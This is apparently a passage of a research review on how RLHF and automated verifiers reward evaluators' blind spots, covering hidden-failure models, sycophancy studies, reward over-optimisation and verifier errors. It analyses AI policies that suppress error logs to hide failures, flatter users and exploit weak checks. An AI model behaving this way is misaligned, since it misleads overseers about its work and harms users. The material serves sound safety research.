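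RLHF selects concealment when p_hide is below the threshold and an attempt with errors logged when it is above, although the attempt will probably fail. With p = 0.1, r = 1 and p_hide = 0.9, stopping has a true value of 1 but appears to be worth −4.4, because the evaluator thinks the silent log probably hides a failure. The attempt with errors logged has a true and apparent value of −2.5. RLHF selects it because its log shows any errors, so the evaluator has no reason to suspect a hidden failure. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true value by 3.5 points.

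In a second example, evaluators' suspicion leads the assistant to produce more text than readers want. The assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Under the default settings the log records only errors, so a quiet success looks the same as not trying. A verbose setting also records success, but the extra text burdens the reader and lowers the reward by r. The formulas of Lang and colleagues correspond to a reward of 5 for success and −1 for failure. When the log mentions only Python, evaluators believe with probability p_default that NumPy was installed quietly. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, and leaving out the reward for Python, which every policy earns, the values are as follows.

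| After installing Python | True value J | J_obs if p_default = 0.9 | J_obs if p_default = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Trusting evaluators reward the assistant for skipping the job, while suspicious ones reward it for verbose logs. The incentive switches at p_default = (p × (6 − r) − 1) / 5, which is 0.3 here. The policies learned in simulation largely matched this prediction. In four exceptions, the assistant still logged verbosely although the formula predicted that it would skip NumPy.

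Skipping the job always scores higher than the quiet installation, whatever the value of p_default, because it leaves the same log as a quiet success and runs no risk of a visible failure.

Lang and colleagues also classify the skipped installation as overjustification, although skipping a job gives the evaluator no information. Mean underestimation falls from 0.25 to zero because the policy no longer produces quiet successes that the evaluator would underrate. The definition is therefore broader than the name suggests, and a drop in underestimation does not by itself show that a policy has become more informative.

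Evaluators can't always get a policy to make the best choice by changing how they compare what they see. Lang and colleagues prove this with three actions, which one might picture as a thorough repair, a cosmetic repair and an open admission that the repair failed. Suppose the two repairs look the same when finished, and the thorough one is the best choice even though it occasionally ends in an open failure. The reward model must give both finished repairs the same score. If that score is higher than the score for an open failure, the policy chooses the cosmetic repair, which never fails openly. If it is lower, the policy chooses to fail openly. If the scores are equal, the policy has no reason to prefer the thorough repair.

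Filan questioned whether overjustification is much of a danger, since he would quite like a robot that works to keep him informed. Emmons agreed that it is not necessarily a new danger. He described it as a tax on being cautious, and also as a counterweight to deception, because the same training that rewards concealing failures also rewards showing successes. The two examples support him that overjustification lowers the payoff, but not on how much. Verbose logging wastes half a point, whereas the futile CUDA attempt turns a gain into a loss.

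Restricting what people see is also not always a sign of bad training. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies a model in which the person and the assistant each have a partial view. In this model, an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with the person's observations, even when the person acts optimally and even when otherwise equivalent actions without interference are available.

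### What feedback can never reveal

Ordinary RLHF goes wrong partly because it ignores the evaluator's limited view. A learning algorithm could account for that view if it used the evaluator's exact belief B and knew which log the evaluator saw. Emmons illustrated the benefit with an evaluator whose screen swaps red and blue. The algorithm learns the wrong preference unless it accounts for the swap, which it can do by reversing the evaluator's answers.

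Knowing the evaluator's belief isn't always enough to determine the return G from their choices, even with unlimited comparisons. Theorem 5.2 describes exactly what remains undetermined. The evaluator's choices depend on G only through its average behind each log, computed with the evaluator's probabilities. Adding another function G′ to G therefore changes no choice if G′ averages to zero behind every log. The set of all such functions is the kernel of B, or ker B. The new return must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, as G is. Functions of that form make up im Γ, where Γ is the operation that adds up state rewards into returns. Lang and colleagues call the overlap, ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the choices determine G up to a constant, which doesn't affect the best policy. Otherwise, several different returns fit the feedback equally well.

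The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two equally likely. The true reward is 10 in both cases, but rewards of 0 for success with errors logged and 20 for success with errors suppressed would have the same average and produce the same choices. An algorithm that settled on the second pair of rewards would teach the assistant to suppress errors, as if people valued it. Emmons gave Filan another example of two behaviours that feedback cannot separate, doing nothing and failing silently. Both leave the same log, so the evaluator cannot reward one without rewarding the other.

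In the NumPy example, the correct reward can be recovered without ambiguity, even though a quiet success and a skipped installation produce the same log. Other runs show how much a visible failure lowers the return. Adding that amount back to the return of a run in which NumPy visibly failed gives the value of skipping it. The algorithm also has the value of the shared log and the probability p_default that the evaluator attached to quiet success, so it can solve for the value of the success. With p_default = 0.9, the log is worth 4.5 more than skipping, and 4.5 / 0.9 gives the correct reward of 5.

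Random errors in what an evaluator sees are easier to correct for than an inability to tell outcomes apart. Lang and colleagues consider two outcomes worth −1 and 2, with an evaluator who sees the correct outcome two-thirds of the time and the wrong one the rest of the time. A rational evaluator who starts out thinking the outcomes equally likely would value the two observations at 0 and 1. The difference shrinks from 3 to 1, but an algorithm that uses the error rate can scale it back up. It could not do so if both outcomes always looked the same, because the evaluator would value them equally.

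Lang and colleagues tested the approach on four versions of their examples, all with r = 1. They computed a synthetic evaluator's choice probabilities for 28 pairs of runs, fitted a reward model to them and calculated its optimal policy. In the table, "belief-aware" means the algorithm used the correct B.

| Setting | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5 | Try, log errors | Try, suppress errors | Try, suppress errors |
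| CUDA, p = 0.1, p_hide = 0.9 | Stop | Try, log errors | Stop |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.9 | Install quietly | Skip | Install quietly |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, p_default = 0.1 | Install quietly | Install verbosely | Install quietly |

Ordinary RLHF failed in all four cases, and the belief-aware version found the best policy in three. Only the two NumPy successes follow from the theory. In the second CUDA case the ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. The problems are also very small, and the evaluator is perfectly known, so the table shows that the method can work but gives little evidence of how it would perform on a real system.

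Correctly modelling the evaluator's beliefs can even produce a worse result than ordinary RLHF. Suppose two actions look the same to the evaluator and are equally good, while a third is visibly different and better. Ordinary RLHF scores all three correctly and chooses the third. A belief-aware algorithm learns only the average value of the two that look alike, so it could assign one an extremely high value and the other an extremely low value, then choose the one it overvalued. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest looking for algorithms that act conservatively when several possible returns fit the feedback.

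In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers small mistakes about B when there is no ambiguity. If the assumed belief differs from the real one by at most a small amount ρ, the error in the inferred return is at most ρ times the size of the true return times a constant. This constant becomes very large when the evaluator's beliefs barely separate different returns.

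Suppose the algorithm in the NumPy example misjudges the evaluator by overstating p_default by five percentage points. If the true figure is 90%, it infers a reward of 4.5 / 0.95, or about 4.7, which is close to 5, and it still learns to install quietly. If the true figure is 10%, it infers 0.5 / 0.15, or about 3.3. That is less than the 4 points for a verbose success, so the algorithm goes back to verbose logging.

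Writing down B for a realistic task would mean listing, for each evaluator, every possible run behind every possible observation. Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling people's expectations about a few relevant features, or letting evaluators question the AI system about what they could not see. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the modelling approach. One special case limits the reward model's input during training to what the evaluator saw.

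### Random views and changing beliefs

Theorem 4.5 requires that a given state always produces the same observation. With random observations, ordinary RLHF no longer recovers G_obs exactly. Suppose evaluators see one of two logs from a run, each half the time. One log is worth 4 points more than a rival run's log, and the other is worth the same as the rival's. The run wins about 98% of comparisons in the first case and 50% in the second, or 74% overall. A reward model fitted to 74% would infer a lead of about 1.05 points, although the average lead is 2. Spot checks of randomly chosen parts of the work are also random observations, so the theorem does not cover them directly. The sum in step 2 still holds, and so does the conclusion for any policy that has a higher J_obs and a lower J, but training is no longer guaranteed to maximise J_obs.

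The model also assumes that the evaluator's belief stays fixed while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues prove that the gap between J_obs and J disappears for an ideal evaluator who knows exactly which policy produced a run, understands the environment and reasons correctly from the evidence. Such an evaluator may still misjudge individual runs, but the errors cancel on average because correct beliefs, averaged over everything the evaluator might see, match the actual frequencies of the runs. An ideal evaluator could even rate a policy without seeing anything, by calculating its expected return.

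In the first CUDA example, this evaluator would know that the error-suppressing policy never stops after installing the drivers. If the log mentioned only drivers, the evaluator would therefore know that a failure had been hidden. The policy's apparent value would fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3, and the evaluator would prefer the policy that logs errors, which has a value of 3.5.

Real evaluators would have to learn about the policy while their ratings change it. Filan called this an equilibrium problem. Training can make an evaluator's belief about the policy false, because evaluators who think deception is likely get a policy that overjustifies, while those who think it is very unlikely get one that deceives. To follow this process with the formulas in the examples, suppose that after each round of training, the evaluator audits some runs of the current policy in full and corrects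 p_hide to match.

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, a trusting evaluator first gets a policy that suppresses errors. The audit shows that every log with only a driver message hid a failure, so p_hide rises to nearly 1. The next round of training selects the best policy, which logs its errors. Driver-only logs then stop appearing, and training keeps selecting the best policy as long as the evaluator remains suspicious of such logs.

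With p = 0.1, the same audits make the evaluator suspicious, and training settles on futile attempts with errors logged, although stopping would be better. The policy never stops after the drivers, so the evaluator never sees an innocent driver-only log and has no reason to trust one. If training began with honest stopping, the audits would lead the evaluator to trust such logs, and the policy would then gain by suppressing errors. The NumPy assistant follows a similar path. When it installs quietly, the evaluator comes to trust quiet logs, so the assistant is rewarded for skipping the job. The evaluator then becomes distrustful, and training settles on verbose logs.

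In these examples, learning from audits eliminates deceptive inflation but can leave overjustification permanently. The ideal evaluator avoids both by applying a different belief to each policy it compares. With p = 0.1, such an evaluator would value the same driver-only log at 1 if the policy always stops honestly and at −5 if it suppresses errors. Evaluators in RLHF compare runs, often without knowing which version of the policy produced them. To match the ideal evaluator, they would need to know in detail how each candidate policy behaves, including when they can't observe it.

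Emmons also mentioned that evaluators could deliberately judge by a belief that leads to good training instead of the one they find most accurate. In the first CUDA example, they would only need to act as though silent logs nearly always hide failures, even after the failures have stopped. But when p is below 1/3, no value of p_hide makes stopping look best, and no value of p_default makes a quiet NumPy installation look best. These cases require more observation or an algorithm that accounts for the evaluator's limited view.

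### How rational the evaluator has to be

Apart from the missing information, the evaluator in this model is unrealistically good. The model assumes that the evaluator averages over every run that could explain what they see, and that an exact formula gives how often they choose the worse option. Real people do not behave this way. Filan found it strange to assume that the rate at which people choose the worse option reveals precisely how much they prefer the better one. He and Emmons agreed that the assumption is generous to RLHF, because the failures appear even when feedback carries that much information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* proves that when a person's choices are noisy in this way, an assistant can have a new incentive to interfere with what the person sees.

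Other assumptions exaggerate the danger. The model and the three-outcome example both assume perfect optimisation, but a real assistant might never try suppressing an error message. A KL penalty might also outweigh a small gain in apparent value. The thresholds in the examples therefore show which behaviour training rewards, but they don't predict how often a trained system will behave that way.

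The model also leaves out an AI system's own reports about its work, because Lang and colleagues assume that what people see depends only on the state of the environment. It therefore does not cover a system that manages somebody's savings and falsely tells them that the savings are growing. Liang and colleagues extend the concern to what people cannot yet predict.

Emmons hoped that hidden information could also model limited reasoning, as when a chess program examines moves that its opponent has no time to consider, but he acknowledged that the paper does not make this precise. The theorems do allow B to be any set of probabilities, however unreasonable. A hurried reader who checks two pages of a report and assumes that the other forty are just as good has such a belief, so a mistake on page 30 does not lower the policy's rating.

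## Measurements of what human evaluators miss and what they reward

Lang and colleagues' theorem describes what follows from evaluators' errors, but not which errors people make. Researchers have measured some of these errors by asking people to judge finished work, without training a policy on their judgments. Such measurements can identify weaknesses that a policy could exploit, but they can't show that a policy would learn to exploit them during training.

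### Confident wording and missed errors

Crowdworkers overlook more factual errors in answers that sound confident. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They used hidden instructions to make some answers cautious and others authoritative. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 of these themselves to estimate the real error rates. The figures below exclude refusals.

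| Style of the answers | Share in which crowdworkers found factual errors | Share in which the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported factual errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. Their reports ranked the styles by error rate in the opposite order to the researchers', so a reward model trained on those reports would have learned to favour the style in which the researchers found the most errors.

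It is fairly certain that the crowdworkers missed errors, but less certain that assertive answers contained more of them. Each of the five styles had only about 60 of the 300 answers, so a few errors could change the researchers' ranking. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for false claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

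A separate group rated the answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. More assertive answers got higher ratings (correlation 0.68), although people may also perceive good answers as more assertive. In an earlier round with 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. These were errors that crowdworkers had noticed, and unnoticed errors can't lower a rating.

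Crowdworkers also had trouble judging one quality separately from another. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers rated it below the alternative answer more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. A good first impression may similarly make people overlook real errors.

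### Preferring agreement to correction

People choosing between chatbot answers also favour agreement with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic collected for training. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

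Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response people preferred in the dataset, but even the strongest features changed a response's chance of being preferred by only about six percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance. Users are often right, so people who prefer responses that agree with the user do not necessarily prefer false ones.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. For each, five crowdworkers chose between a paragraph that defended the misconception and one that refuted it. They usually preferred the refutation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 behaved similarly, and it preferred the defence 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

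The test was hard for the crowdworkers, who could not look anything up. Each defence was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts by a model instructed to deceive, and the researchers describe no such selection for the refutations. The result is therefore more relevant to a heavily optimised policy than to an ordinary chatbot. Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. The researchers concede that a few of their misconceptions may be true, so choosing the defence may not always have been a mistake.

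The paper also reports that the reward model preferred the defence 95% of the time when the alternative was a bare denial such as "I don't think that's right." Much of this preference may have been for an explanation of any kind, since a bare denial explains nothing.

More recent work suggests that the preference for agreement is uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) checks three sets of human comparisons, including votes from Chatbot Arena, with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average, and ties were common. The largest preferences for validation often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. This is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favoured agreement on a minority of factual questions. Training on such data would reward a policy for flattering users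 on some subjects and correcting them on others, and an average over all subjects could hide the flattery.

### Rating advice about one's own conduct

The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions they judged, but someone who asks a chatbot about their own quarrel has a stake in the answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on such cases with 2,405 people in the United States.

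In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In one of these, the researchers also told some participants that the reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

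The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after a supportive reply than after a critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Rated quality of the reply | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, varying stated source | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
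| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the supportive replies more and were more willing to use the same source again. After the live chat, they rated their likelihood of returning 13% higher with the supportive chatbot. A company that trained on ratings or return visits would therefore have rewarded the supportive version.

The imagined disputes are better evidence that people approved of worse advice, because the forum's verdict provides a standard independent of the participants. The live chats have no such standard, since nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. The critical chatbot condemned users whatever they had done, and may have persuaded some blameless people to apologise. The live-chat experiment shows that people prefer support to condemnation, which would also push training towards support, but it doesn't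 show that the support was wrong.

None of the experiments included a neutral adviser, partly because people often took neutral replies as support. The higher ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism as much as a liking for flattery.

Participants had little sense that a supportive reply was one-sided. Cheng and colleagues report that, in the live chats, participants called the supportive chatbot objective or fair about as often as the critical one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not measurably weaken the effect of a supportive reply on their judgement, so labelling the product as AI would probably not have corrected the ratings.

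Shapira and colleagues conjectured that users would reward agreement more than independent annotators do if people often share the misconception they are rating. The advantage in rated quality was no larger for people discussing their own conflict than for people imagining somebody else's, but these experiments don't settle the question because the replies also differed between them.

### Experts judging research proposals

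A research proposal is harder to judge than a family dispute, because nobody knows whether the project will succeed until someone carries it out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much experienced AI safety researchers agree about such proposals, to test whether AI models can predict the researchers' preferences.

Baig and colleagues used a model to write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals together.

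Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched another's 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was higher when a researcher reported strong confidence, at 59% before discussion and 68% after it. But the 68% is imprecise because it is based on only 65 comparisons, fewer than one in five of those made after discussion.

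The benchmark keeps a preference only if the researcher was strongly confident in it after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. These criteria, along with a limit on how often any proposal could appear, left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores agreed with the recorded preference on an estimated 77% of them. Without this selection, experts would agree much less often. Nobody carried out the projects, so the 77% measures agreement rather than accuracy, and researchers who share a mistaken assumption will agree with each other.

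The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the recorded preferences 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

Replacing the experts with an AI judge would also introduce other errors. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding that question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A policy trained against such a judge could raise its score by repeating the question's wording.

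Disagreement on this scale would mainly make training on the experts' ratings inefficient if their errors were unrelated, because disagreement alone is not a bias that a policy can exploit. The risk is that any minor taste the experts share, perhaps for clear prose or a familiar method, makes up much of what a reward model can learn from them when they agree so little about quality. *TASTE* was not designed to measure such shared tastes.

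### Ratings given before the outcome

Spending longer with the work does not make up for not seeing its consequences. In 2010 the economists Scott Carrell and James West published *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, a study of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. It compared students' ratings of their professors with the students' results in later courses.

The academy randomly assigns students to sections of its core courses. All sections of a course follow the same syllabus and take the same exams, and the follow-on courses in mathematics, science and engineering are compulsory. Differences in later results between professors' students can therefore be attributed to the professors. This comparison would be unreliable at most universities, because ambitious students may seek out particular professors and students who struggled may avoid the next course.

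Carrell and West measured how well a professor's students did in the current course and in follow-on courses, and how they rated the professor. Professors whose students did better in the current course tended to receive higher ratings, but their students tended to do worse in the follow-on courses. The evidence was clearest for introductory calculus. Less experienced professors tended to produce better results than more experienced ones in the current course, but worse results in the follow-on courses.

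Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may keep more closely to the exam material, while experienced ones teach more broadly and give students a deeper understanding. Students who find the first course harder may also develop better study habits. In either case, students gave higher ratings to the professors who prepared them less well, even after a whole term of teaching.

Like the ratings, the common exam was a misleading guide to the eventual outcome, although it was an objective test that the students could not sway. Holmstrom and Milgrom saw this danger in paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. An evaluator who checks approval against another immediate measure may find that the two agree even though both favour work that leads to a worse eventual outcome.

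The study covers one unusual institution, and the differences between professors were small compared with those between students. The professors also were not repeatedly selected for high ratings, as a policy is in training, so the later results might have suffered more under stronger pressure. The closest parallel in AI is a tutor whose explanations leave students satisfied and ready for this week's quiz but unprepared for next year's course.

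### Whether time, expertise or pay would help

Evaluators in several of these studies made the same mistake of using something they could easily perceive, such as a confident tone, support or progress in the current course, to judge something they could not. Better working conditions might reduce this, but the evidence is indirect because none of the studies varied time, expertise or pay on its own.

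The crowdworkers probably missed some errors because they were rushing. Hosking and colleagues paid them 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, which rewarded speed. Median earnings exceeded £13 an hour, which is a reasonable rate, but it means that a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, workers had to check both answers for seven kinds of error. The instructions also asked them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, which left little time for reading.

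The experts in *TASTE* received professional rates and more time, but a reader of the forum post about it calculated that they had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The recorded discussions partly support this objection. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, 6% to text that confused both, and 9% to one of them not knowing earlier work. More time or clearer writing might resolve these. But rereading the proposal would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about empirical matters, such as whether a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

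Expertise clearly helps where an answer can be checked. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in assertive answers at about eleven times the rate crowdworkers did. They may also have taken longer and cared more about the result, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Experts judging research proposals agreed only slightly more often than chance before they discussed them. Expertise would not have let the Air Force students see their results in a course they had not yet taken.

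Using more evaluators reduces only some errors. Averaging many scores cancels out disagreements specific to individuals, which may be most of the problem in *TASTE*, but it doesn't remove a bias that most evaluators share, such as a preference for assertive answers.

A checklist may be an easier way to improve evaluations. Hosking and colleagues found that people who first checked for specific errors gave overall ratings that followed those errors more closely than the ratings of people who had not. But the crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers were also using a checklist, which could only make them take account of the errors they had noticed.

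## Experiments in which the true score is known

To test whether a policy learns to exploit evaluators' mistakes, researchers must train it and measure its true reward throughout. Having experts judge every stage of a run is too expensive, so researchers often replace the human evaluator with a model or a program and treat its score as the true reward.

Gao and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2022.

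1. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters takes the place of the human. It compares 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions and always prefers the answer that it scores higher.
2. The researchers train a smaller proxy reward model, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and keep the rest for testing.
3. They optimise a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against the proxy, by best-of-N sampling or by reinforcement learning, and record both scores along the way.

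The optimisation never uses the gold score, so the researchers can measure how that score changes during optimisation. One of their questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" "A sponge" scored highest on a small proxy when there were ten answers to choose from, but a tornado full of sharp debris scored highest when there were a hundred. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

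### The shape of the curve

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, and set the starting policy's gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score closely follows

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are fitted to the results, and this β is unrelated to the optimisation pressure β in the earlier formulas. In the best-of-N formula, α is the initial rate at which the gold score rises, and β determines how soon the curve bends down.

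The best-of-N curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats of KL divergence, and the gold score there is 1. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so 4 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

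The same calculation for reinforcement learning gives the second column below. The last two rows hold for any positive α and β.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak (d) | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain remaining at twice the peak's KL divergence | 83% | 92% |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the peak's | About 7.4 times the peak's |

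Overshooting the peak slightly therefore does little damage, but going far beyond it does much more. In the invented example, best-of-N would lose 17% of its gain at an N of about 8,100.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000 and tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. The reinforcement-learning formula is less reliable for small changes because its slope is infinite at the start. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

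Gao and colleagues suggest that α is lower than the rate at which the proxy score rises because some of the selection is for random error in the proxy. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped improving the answers. Random error alone would not make the true score decline if the errors were independent of quality and had light tails.

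### Larger reward models and more comparisons

β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, so a larger reward model delayed the decline in the true score and raised its peak, but did not make early training more productive.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one was not quicker to exploit the proxy. It started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers warned that models capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model might not follow the paper's curves at all.

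Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. More data raised the gold score and reduced the decline, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one, using a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The highest gold score that best-of-N reached rose linearly with √(log M), which explained 97–99% of its variation when the labels contained no noise.

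This formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Repeating the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion. That extrapolation is uncertain, because a straight line in log M fits the smallest proxy almost equally well and gives 150 million. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, so the formula is untested for reinforcement learning.

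### What the gold score stands for

The gold model's labels are correct by definition in these experiments, so all the damage comes from the proxy's failure to predict them. In ordinary RLHF, people provide the labels and the gold score corresponds to their approval, so the peak of Gao's curve is the point where approval would start to fall. The quality of the work would be a third curve, which this design cannot measure. If evaluators like confident mistakes, quality could start to fall while approval is still rising.

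The gold scorer also reads the whole answer, and its score depends on nothing else, so a policy cannot gain by hiding a failed step from it, as the software assistant could in Lang and colleagues' examples. The curves therefore describe over-optimisation of an imperfect prediction and give no estimate of how much hidden work would add to it.

A gold model's scores can also be wrong. In the published sample of answers to the riddle about holes, a pothole "that allows water to penetrate its cavity" got the highest gold score, slightly above the correct answer, a sponge.

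### Rising rewards and hidden errors

Tasks with a definite right answer don't need a fallible gold scorer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which a program, called a verifier, accepts or rejects each response. The paper assumes the verifier accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones. If it accepts a share p of all responses, and a share q of those are wrong, the reward is p but the share of correct responses is p(1 − q).

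If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 30%, the share of correct responses rises from 54% to 56%. If q instead rises to 40%, that share falls to 48%, although the reward is the same. The share of correct responses falls whenever p times the rate at which q rises exceeds (1 − q) times the rate at which p rises.

The theory of the three-outcome policy suggested that when disguised failures and correct work score the same, their ratio never changes. Moya and colleagues show that this need not hold when training adjusts a policy's parameters step by step. Two effects can change the ratio:

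- The adjustments that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones may help accepted errors even more. A policy learning to produce a correct ending might do so by copying, for instance.
- Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses, so they gain more influence as they become more common.

In the simplest case, with one response of each kind, the evaluator accepts both the correct response and the disguised failure, and whichever is already more common gains on the other. A disguised failure can therefore displace the correct response without scoring higher. In small simulations, correctness rose throughout when 10% of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell from the beginning when 50% were.

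Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

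This experiment is closer to the case where the evaluator cannot see all of the work than Gao's is, because the verifier ignores most of the answer. But the researchers planted the hint, and 30% of the examples they used to prepare the model were errors that the verifier accepted. The result shows how completely a policy can come to rely on an available shortcut, but not how often it would find one unaided.

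### Why the training record cannot settle it

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding the accepted errors by studying training records if the only feedback comes from the verifier. Two tasks can have the same prompts and the same verifier, even though every accepted response is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. Training on either task starts from the same policy, samples the same responses, receives the same rewards and makes the same updates. The records are therefore identical, so any method that flags accepted errors in the second task also flags them in the first, where there are none.

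We can know that some accepted responses are wrong without knowing which ones. Whatever method we use to label a given accepted response as right or wrong, some possible standard of correctness fits everything in the record and makes the label wrong at least half the time. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer errors without also reducing correct work. These ambiguities with an automatic checker correspond to those that Lang and colleagues found in human feedback.

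The proof does not cover a monitor that knows something else about the task. Anyone who knows the digit rules could see the problem by reading a few responses. Moya and colleagues supplied such knowledge through audits, which revealed whether an accepted response was correct, and used the results to steer training away from the errors. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

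### Which errors a policy learns to use

A verifier's overall error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors harm training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on a random 40% of the questions, and the policy reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also reports that overall measures of a verifier's quality do not reliably predict how training will go.

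Most of these experiments used errors that the researchers had created. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) instead examined flaws in a set of code tests already in use. Gupta and Joshi report that these flaws inflated the training reward but left accuracy on other problems unchanged, and that the policy did not exploit them more over 800 steps. They also note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used models from the Qwen family.

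### Training against a rubric

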